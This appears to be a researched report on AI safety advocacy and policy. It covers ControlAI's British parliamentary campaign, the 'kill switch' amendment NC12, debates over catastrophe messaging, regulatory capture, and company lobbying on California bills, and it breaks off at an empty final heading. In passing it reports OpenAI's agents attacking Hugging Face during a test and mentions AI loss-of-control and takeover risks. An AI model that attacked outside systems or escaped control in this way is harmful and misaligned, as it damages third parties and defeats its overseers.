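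The major funders may also have narrowed the range of groups. In a reply to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of forum posts by Muehlhauser, a critic argued that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, was very reluctant to fund right-of-centre organisations. People who might have founded such groups would learn not to try. The claim is hard to check because it concerns grants that nobody applied for.

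Leicht and Segerie want opposite changes. Segerie thinks safety advocates arrive at international meetings with too many different demands, and wants them to agree on one, as the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons did before it won the Nobel Peace Prize. Leicht thinks no safety proposal is yet good enough to deserve that much agreement, and would prefer that safety groups argue in public. They may both be right about the places they know best, since Segerie works mostly with European and international bodies and Leicht is writing about Washington.

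With more variety, the funders would lose some control. New groups need senior people whom people in Washington already trust, and Leicht warns that such hires may accept a donor's views on AI but will not take orders about tactics.

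## Should advocates speak openly of extinction or ask for modest rules?

Advocates who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone must decide whether to say so when they meet a legislator. They can describe the danger and ask for binding limits on the most powerful systems. Or they can ask for something smaller, such as incident reports or more money for model testing, which a legislator can support without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

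Gabriel Alfour argues that advocates should speak openly of extinction. He devised the strategy of ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In February 2026 he wrote that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that most AI policy groups were not telling them. He said these groups worried too much about respectability and the Overton window, the range of proposals that people in politics think they can voice without losing credibility.

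Alfour describes influence as a sequence of getting politicians' attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because politicians want to stay alive like everyone else. He thinks other groups have wrongly treated it as the hard one. He also argues that people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear.

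He says worried people stay silent because they have more comfortable alternatives. A researcher can join an AI company's safety team, a policy specialist can join a think tank, and a donor can fund either, all without saying anything awkward to a politician. His explanation is hard to test, because people could make the same choices for the reasons they give.

People who prefer modest requests often share Alfour's fears. One of his critics would rather see more support for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and thinks nobody yet knows which approach works better. Blunt talk can also make policymakers less willing to listen. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said after the AI summit in Delhi that global policy circles find talk of powerful AI impolite because they see "artificial general intelligence" as an American imperialist idea.

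Segerie, the head of CeSIA, reports Ball's remark in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Segerie wants much more open discussion of catastrophe, but he accepts that an advocate may leave the subject out of a first meeting if she can win something that doesn't depend on it. He objects to stopping there, because officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

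The two camps differ partly because they want different laws. A legislator will vote for incident reporting if someone tells her it is cheap and sensible. She is unlikely to vote to halt a profitable line of research unless she believes the danger is real, so a group that wants a halt eventually has to talk about the danger.

### Evidence of self-censorship

Segerie says that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him, including his own, CeSIA, are vague about it in public. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website because someone argued that the site would look more institutional without it. Segerie now thinks this was a mistake.

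Segerie's best example is a joint submission that about ten civil society organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which calls for governments to agree on things AI must never do. The submission refers repeatedly to "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but names no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters hoped it would help them gain access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA spent two weeks pressing them to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Segerie calls the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet. His account is good evidence that some groups leave out what they believe, because he knew both their views and their reasons.

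He also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance for particular terms:

| Term or subject | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The search matched exact strings, so it missed anyone who expressed the same concern in other words. When a reader looked for the idea, about 7% of submissions, or a little over 100, raised something like loss of control over AI. Segerie then read the submissions that an analysis had flagged as mentioning AI pursuing its own goals. He found only about ten that discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence, still under 1% of all submissions.

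The UN count is weaker evidence of self-censorship than the joint letter. It shows that few organisations raised extinction, but most of the others may never have believed it was a risk. A group that works on disability rights or rural internet access isn't concealing its views when it leaves out superintelligence. The count does support another of Segerie's claims, that officials who read such consultations will rarely see extinction mentioned.

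### Starting from jobs, children or data centres

Some advocates want to begin with harms that people already care about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents this case through several organisers, including Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First. McCoy argues that AI safety arguments will never match the industry's money and influence unless the field allies itself with groups of voters who have power of their own. Those voters mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He regards these issues as symptoms of a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power, and sees extinction risk as part of the same problem.

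Some experimental evidence supports this. Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act after reading about various AI harms. On an index that put environmental harms at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. Segerie cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation report suggesting that people may come to worry about catastrophe through something closer to them, such as work or mental health. He thinks much past advocacy may therefore have been wasted.

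These findings concern the public, so they don't refute Alfour. A citizen deciding whether to sign a petition is in a different position from a legislator who has half an hour with a specialist and some responsibility for national security. Warnings of extinction could work badly on a leaflet and still work well in a private briefing.

Leicht opposes a popular movement for AI safety. He fears that it would become an "omnicause", a bundle of everyone's complaints, and that existential risk would drop out of whatever law passed. He also thinks the demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a clumsy campaign could waste the credibility of the field's experts. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains.

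Leicht's worry is most justified where allies want the same measure for different reasons. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use may drop their opposition if the operator improves the cooling system, which does nothing about the models trained inside. But public attention is less fixed than people on both sides sometimes assume. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and America, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

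Another objection concerns honesty. Before its current campaign, ControlAI ran one against deepfakes. A critic called the deepfake campaign misleading, guessing that the group really wanted to slow AI down and did not think deepfakes were especially dangerous. Alfour denied that the campaign misled anyone. If the critic is right about the motive, ControlAI did what Alfour now condemns in others.

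The objection applies to hiding one's reasons, not to forming alliances. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, tells people that extinction is his main concern and that jobs and children are "side roads" to it, so parents who join him know what he wants. An advocate who campaigns on children's chatbots but hides her real reason risks losing the parents who joined her, and her reputation with officials, when somebody finds out.

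Sherman's career also shows a hazard of blunt speech. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man who had written online about existential risk and was accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer's article argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced comparable attacks on oil executives.

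### ControlAI's campaign in the British parliaments

Alfour's approach has had one substantial test. ControlAI knew no British parliamentarians when it began emailing them in December 2024. About three of its staff briefed those who agreed to meet and asked each to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

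These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community. They disclose that their group collaborates with ControlAI, that some ControlAI staff founded the group, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Much of their data also came from ControlAI. Given these ties, readers should check the reasoning behind their conclusion that funding ControlAI's work with lawmakers is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

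About 48.5% of meetings with politicians who did not already support the campaign led to a signature. That is a high rate for a subject most of them had barely heard of, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and the assessors don't say how many ignored the emails. The rate also leaves out politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is 78, so more than 40 of the 125 signatories seem to have signed without being persuaded by a briefing. This is consistent with Alfour's view that persuasion is easy, but also with signing meaning very little.

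The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns:

| Campaign | Who signed or joined | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | Commitment, as the assessors rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | High |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | High |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Moderate |
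| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Moderate to high |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Low |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Medium |
| Results UK (global poverty) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Low |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | High |
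| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | Very low |

They place ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment and say it had fewer resources and advantages than the other campaigns. Part of this is right. The other campaigns started with causes that politicians already recognised, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began.

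The ranking changes if only MPs, who have most of the power, are counted. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour had 192 after about five and a half years, which is also roughly 35 a year, and the People's Pledge gained 87 in one year. Counting only MPs is a little unfair to ControlAI, because its few staff also spent time on peers and devolved legislators. But ControlAI leads Zero Hour, which the assessors call its closest analogue, only if those other legislators are included.

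ControlAI was also most likely to do well on recruitment speed, since its method was to collect signatures. The Greenpeace and Palestine campaigns weren't mainly trying to recruit parliamentarians. The Big Ask obtained a Climate Change Act three and a half years after it began. ControlAI has had less time, but it would have to meet that standard.

### How much is a signature worth?

The strongest objection came from a reader who replied to Alfour in February 2026, when the campaign had 112 supporters. He counted 35 of the 650 MPs among them and searched online for what five of these had said about AI. One, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes and the environmental effects of data centres. He doubted that any MP ranked AI takeover among their top five issues. He also pointed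 out that 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion critical of AI that month, so a few dozen signatures might show only that some MPs dislike AI.

Five MPs are a tiny sample, and an online search misses private work. Still, the wording of ControlAI's statement supports the critic. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver "on its promise" to regulate the most powerful systems. A Labour MP who signed was asking her own party's government to keep a promise. Signing didn't require her to say that she expected extinction or to support a ban on superintelligence, so it is hard to see why the assessors rated it as a high commitment.

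Alfour replied that his point was about the advice ControlAI had received, not the campaign's impact. Experts had said that politicians could not hear about extinction and binding regulation, and he argued that 112 politicians had shown them to be wrong. He added that the critic had overlooked more than 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on an international moratorium on superintelligence. The critic admitted forgetting the debates but wasn't impressed, because the Lords has little power and, by his estimate, discusses five to ten subjects every working day.

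Alfour is right that British politicians were willing to be associated with extinction risk, and anyone who predicted otherwise was wrong. The campaign's later progress in Canada, where one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months and parliamentary hearings followed, suggests that Britain wasn't a fluke. But his essay also accused people in testing organisations and cautious think tanks of wasting the field's money on work that fails. To support that accusation, he would need to show that his approach gets better results than theirs, and the signatures aren't evidence of that.

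Another reader argued that signing a vague statement may take only attention and information, but passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires legislators to accept the advocates' worldview. Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

### What happened to amendment NC12

Then, on 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, went further than signing a statement. He proposed a new clause, NC12, for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he had drafted with input from ControlAI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake and an independent. In June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies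 Debate* (2026), Sobel told MPs in a separate debate that AI and data centres were one of two types of national emergency the country should prepare for.

NC12 would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The emergency had to involve a compromised network, an AI system that helped cause it, and a reasonable likelihood of large-scale damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and practise using it. Ministers would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

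ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this last phrase as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. That is a generous description, since the clause only lists superintelligent systems as examples of a wider class that ministers must consider in a report. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in NC12. To fit the text into a bill on cyber security, allies of the most outspoken campaign in the field wrote about infrastructure and emergency planning, much as an advocate of modest requests would have done.

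Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government had not endorsed the proposal. The bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in April, and the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, together with many other amendments. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes NC12 and a speech by Sobel.

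The Commons never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes on amendments that day, all on other proposals. MPs then passed the bill without NC12. A vote would almost certainly have gone against it, because the government had a large majority. The government used that majority to defeat a proposed strategy on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77, though the strategy's sponsor said it had support from across the House (Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) gives the same count).

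Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords' committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, later proposed his own "kill switch" in the House of Lords. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Clement-Jones may have taken the idea from NC12, though someone with his experience could have thought of it independently.

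On 19 October the government then tabled its own amendment on AI-enabled cyber risks, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticised the amendment for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. ControlAI's statement had asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which these powers would partly provide.

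That is not enough to credit ControlAI with the government's amendment. Its allies had asked for power to shut systems down, whereas the government proposed inspection and testing. The government also faced more immediate pressures. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko cited the attack in support of amendments to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. A hundred companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that AI-run cyberattacks would spread within months. The department that wrote the bill had been abolished, and the one that took over proposed 64 amendments. ControlAI had mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, while AI companies met ministers regularly. ControlAI's campaign could still have made officials more willing to act after July,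 but only the officials' papers or testimony could show that.

ControlAI can much more plausibly claim credit for the 125 recorded positions, since it wrote the statement and asked people to sign it, and some of the credit for the wording of NC12. It also introduced the subject to legislators, most of whom, by its account, hadn't heard of it. By late October 2026, none of this had led to a provision in British law.

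## Do safety arguments serve the companies they are meant to restrain?

ControlAI wants binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models. Many critics think warnings like ControlAI's end up helping those companies, and they have three different complaints. One is that safety rules cost so much to obey that smaller rivals can't compete (exclusion). Another is that talk of a distant catastrophe crowds out rules on the harms AI does now (distraction). The last is that companies use the language of safety to get voluntary standards instead of the binding oversight they might have faced (substitution).

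Critics often combine two charges, that safety arguments help established companies exclude competitors and that they take the place of regulation. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that catastrophe narratives draw attention from harms such as water depletion and invasive surveillance, and that they can also support licences and computing thresholds that, depending on their design, favour established laboratories. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports a nearly opposite complaint from *Nature*, whose editors wrote in 2023 that talk of doomsday weakens calls for regulation. Excluding competitors requires strict, enforced rules, while replacing regulation with talk of safety requires that there be none. A company could pursue one in California and the other in Brussels, but it can't get both from the same rule,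 so evidence for one charge often counts against the other.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and smaller rivals

The usual model for exclusion comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Some American states and counties banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers quietly supported the bans. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of backer were the ones that lasted.

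The bootleggers-and-Baptists model doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong. It is most useful for predicting how a rule will be worded. A ban on Sunday drinking would have suited the Baptists at least as well as a ban on Sunday sales, but the bootleggers needed the ban on sales.

In the late 1970s, for example, American rules required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. Burning western coal would often have cut sulphur more cheaply. The scrubber requirement is therefore much better evidence of the eastern producers' influence than the existence of a clean-air law is.

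The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Marc Andreessen made the same comparison in a 2023 essay, in which the bootleggers were chief executives hoping for a government-approved cartel. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points out that Andreessen's own opposition to regulation suits his firm's AI investments. A campaign against a rule can also have bootleggers, and its Baptists may be people who believe in open-source software or free markets.

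Exclusion works through costs that don't grow with the size of the company. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing, audits and lawyers. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, perhaps its entire profit. A company with $50 billion would spend 0.01% and might be glad to, if the law finished off a competitor. The result changes if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million:

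| Annual revenue | Share spent without the threshold | Share spent with it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | None |
| $499 million | 1% | None |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The smallest company now has a slight advantage over the largest. The burden is heaviest just above the exemption threshold, where a company pays a hundred times the share that the largest company pays. The exemption may also reduce safety, because a laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any customers could train a dangerous model without being covered.

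A threshold based on a model's properties, such as the computing used to train it, may not protect small firms for long. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that because the frontier moves so fast, today's threshold will later catch many more models, including those of firms that can't afford to comply. He would rather regulate frontier companies as a whole than particular models.

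Safety rules are a small part of the barrier to entry for companies trying to build the best models. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that this market tends towards natural monopoly because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to supply to each additional customer. Scarce talent, data and computing power also keep newcomers out. If a training run costs $1 billion, spending $5 million on compliance adds 0.5%. Vipra and Korinek still warn that incumbents may use strategic lobbying to deter entrants. A licence that an agency could refuse would be a far higher barrier than a $5 million compliance cost.

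### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation that safety arguments are used to shut out competitors came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 he responded to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic described his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

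Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws. He also cited SB 53, a California law on frontier developers that Anthropic had endorsed that September. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies.

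The arithmetic supports Amodei on start-ups. Sacks's claim about who caused the state laws is also doubtful, since legislators had their own reasons to introduce AI bills and Anthropic had declined to support the original version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047. The narrower charge that SB 53 favors Anthropic over other large developers is harder to dismiss. The law makes them publish a safety framework, and Anthropic already had one, so complying cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. But OpenAI and Google had published frameworks too, so few large rivals were at that disadvantage.

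### Does fear of catastrophe displace present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument step by step. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies keep discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Together, these effects are said to draw attention away from the harms of existing systems.

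Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in investment in generative AI. Funding grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the talk of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so he has an interest in the paper's conclusion, though readers can check its reasoning.

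The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) are the best direct test, and they found that stories about existential risk don't reduce concern about immediate harms. One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about catastrophe, a second group read five about immediate harms and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and how significant those outcomes were.

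In the first study, of 3,000 Americans, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them. In the second study, split equally between Britain and the United States, one result favoured the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction for the number of tests this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). In the third study, of 4,800 Americans, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

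These experiments are fairly good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a participant could rate every harm as serious, while a committee chair with one hearing slot has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

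The evidence about institutions is patchy and mixed. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with wider harms to society. It looks as if these topics drew attention away from present harms, although the organisers said other bodies were already handling those. In the same month, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

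Congress is a difficult case for the critics. It never passed a licensing law, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A legislature preoccupied with extinction would have been more likely to pass a licensing law than the Take It Down Act. But nobody knows how many other laws on present harms Congress might have passed if senators had heard less about catastrophe.

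Technical research can neglect present harms for reasons other than a focus on catastrophic risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned cognitive and mental health, including addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills. The most common safety topics were false information and discrimination, which are also present harms. *Brainrot* suggests that researchers and companies prefer problems that the law already covers, that they can easily identify, or that affect whether customers trust a product. The study did not count papers on loss of control, so its figures can't rule out that work on catastrophic risk displaced some research on present harms.

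Experts' worries are spread widely, which suggests that talk of catastrophe has had at most a limited influence on their priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

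### Voluntary standards in place of binding rules

The charge of substitution best fits the general record of lobbying, since companies usually defend the status quo, and in Washington the status quo is few binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives a detailed account of how substitution might work. It starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that companies can use computer code to reduce the law's burden on them. The designers of file-sharing networks, for example, tried to build them so that copyright law would be hard to apply. Yew and Judge call this avoidance, and add that companies can also use technology to change what future law will require.

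Google's 2021 comments on the European Union's draft AI Act are an example of avoidance. Google asked the EU to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that the developer never collects the raw data. It argued that developers using these techniques might be unable to show that they met the draft's data requirements or to give regulators direct access to datasets. Federated learning may well protect users, but Google was also using it to argue against inspection. The final Act does not explicitly exempt it.

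Yew and Judge's main example of change is safety testing. Frontier developers publicly commit to adding safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable. These commitments are reassuring only if the tests work, so the companies describe the tests as rigorous. When governments consider binding rules, the same companies stress that the science of testing is young. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 submission, and Amodei wrote of SB 1047 in 2024 that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research on testing, which gives the voluntary commitments more authority.

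Officials can repeat a company's description of its own safeguards. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model obeys them. Government testing doesn't necessarily let the public check such claims. Yew and Judge cite reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute often keeps its results and companies' responses to them confidential.

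Yew and Judge argue that these techniques serve the companies, but they do not claim that the techniques fail or that companies adopted them in bad faith. This makes their argument easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the companies' arguments were also correct. The science of testing was immature in 2024, and a law that prescribed particular tests would probably have included some bad ones. Even a company that welcomed oversight could have advised against such a law. But immature science is a much weaker reason to have no binding duties, because a law can require companies to test and report without specifying the tests.

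Voluntary standards can also become law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that companies had been writing for themselves, with fines for breaking it. Companies still write the frameworks, so the law stops them from quietly ignoring their own promises but leaves them a good deal of freedom to decide what to promise.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* finds the companies' conduct more revealing than their arguments. The government let industry lead through voluntary agreements on testing, and then much of the industry fought SB 1047, which AI Now regards as a narrow bill with baseline duties for the largest companies. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is broader but less informative. It surveyed 100 articles about the EU's negotiations and three AI summits and found 249 cases that fit its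 patterns of corporate capture. Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and fitting a pattern doesn't establish that.

Binding rules would still be vulnerable to regulatory capture. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), on which Dickinson draws, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is especially open to capture, partly because companies know more than officials. Regulators who have to ask companies what is safe may end up enforcing the companies' own view of safety.

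Much of this is also true of aviation, which has become extremely safe under regulators who depend on manufacturers for data. Metcalf's supporters could point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after American regulators had delegated much of the model's certification to Boeing. The record suggests that capture is a real danger but officials can guard against it. Dickinson would avoid the problem by relying mostly on general law, such as negligence and fraud. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

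### What the companies supported and opposed

Companies' motives are hard to observe, but their positions and requests are on record. If they talked about safety mostly to exclude competitors, the largest developers should have welcomed binding rules, but several opposed them.

| Company or group | Proposal | Position | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | EU AI Act, 2021 draft | Sought changes | Open-source software left out; priority for privacy techniques |
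| OpenAI | Federal licensing, 2023 | For | Licences only above a capability threshold |
| OpenAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Federal rules instead |
| AI Alliance, including Meta and IBM | SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Exceptions for open-source models |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Critical, later mildly favourable | Less prescriptive duties |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | SB 1047, 2024 | For | No public conditions |
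| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | For | Exemption for smaller companies |
| OpenAI | National safety rules, September 2026 | For | Mandatory rules |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If safety rules mainly protected incumbents, these companies should have been among the bill's beneficiaries. Musk supported it even though xAI would have had to comply, which simple self-interest doesn't easily explain. But he was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and may have liked a law that burdened it.

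Anthropic's record fits its stated beliefs better than it fits Sacks's charge, but it doesn't prove that the company holds those beliefs. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 before it came to view the bill more favourably, and it has since spent money on elections to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. The spending shows that the company cares about the outcome, but it would care whether it feared catastrophe or competition.

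OpenAI has changed its position more often. It called for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and the company may have concluded that voluntary safeguards weren't enough. It may also have expected regulation after the attack and wanted to help write it, or still hoped that one federal law would override the states'. Its push for mandatory rules is consistent with all of these motives. The bill it is willing to support, and what it asks for in exchange, will be better evidence of its motives.

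A company might ask for protection from lawsuits. Ball proposes a framework in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered for oversight. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability (private claims for damages) when customers misused their models. Ball openly presents this as an incentive, and it might raise safety standards. But the protection could be worth more to a developer than the cost of certification, so a developer's support for the scheme wouldn't show that it welcomed oversight for its own sake.

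### When a company gains from a good rule

A company can profit from a rule that also protects everyone else. Suppose two developers could each avoid $50 million in expected losses from accidents by spending $20 million on testing before a release. Testing takes a month, and a company that waits while the other releases its model loses $300 million in sales, so neither will test alone. If a law makes both of them wait, neither loses sales to the other and each is $30 million better off. The public gains too, because some of the accidents would have harmed it. Even if both companies lobbied for this law and profited from it, it would not be capture.

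*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result with a formal model in which one company builds a general-purpose system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. A weak standard for the specialist alone can leave the product less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards for both companies commit each to do its part, and the product ends up safer and more capable than it would be without regulation.

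This result matters for the common industry position that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. IBM, for example, has argued for this approach, which would put most of the duties on the companies that apply models. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that IBM's proposal would backfire, but it suggests that officials should examine requests for lighter rules as carefully as requests for stricter ones.

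As with the coal scrubbers, the details of a rule are the best guide to whether it is self-serving or a good rule that happens to be profitable. If a company fights a cheaper rule that would protect the public equally well, it probably wants its rivals to bear the extra cost. Anthropic's support for the $500 million exemption counts in its favour on this test. Support for a rule that could seriously hurt Anthropic itself, such as one letting an outside auditor delay its next model, would be stronger evidence.

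Comparing what a company's lobbyists ask for in private with what its executives ask for in public would also help, but federal lobbying filings don't record which side a company took. After a law takes effect, economists could check whether fewer companies entered the market and whether developers had fewer serious accidents, though with so few frontier developers this could take many years.

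## Did lobbying change the text of American state laws?

Lobbying changed the text in several places where dated letters can be fairly compared with successive drafts. California and New York have passed the best-known American laws on frontier AI, and both publish each version of a bill, so anyone can compare a company's requests with the next draft. This comparison works best for single clauses. Governors made the largest decisions, which their own preferences explain about as well as lobbying does.

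### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

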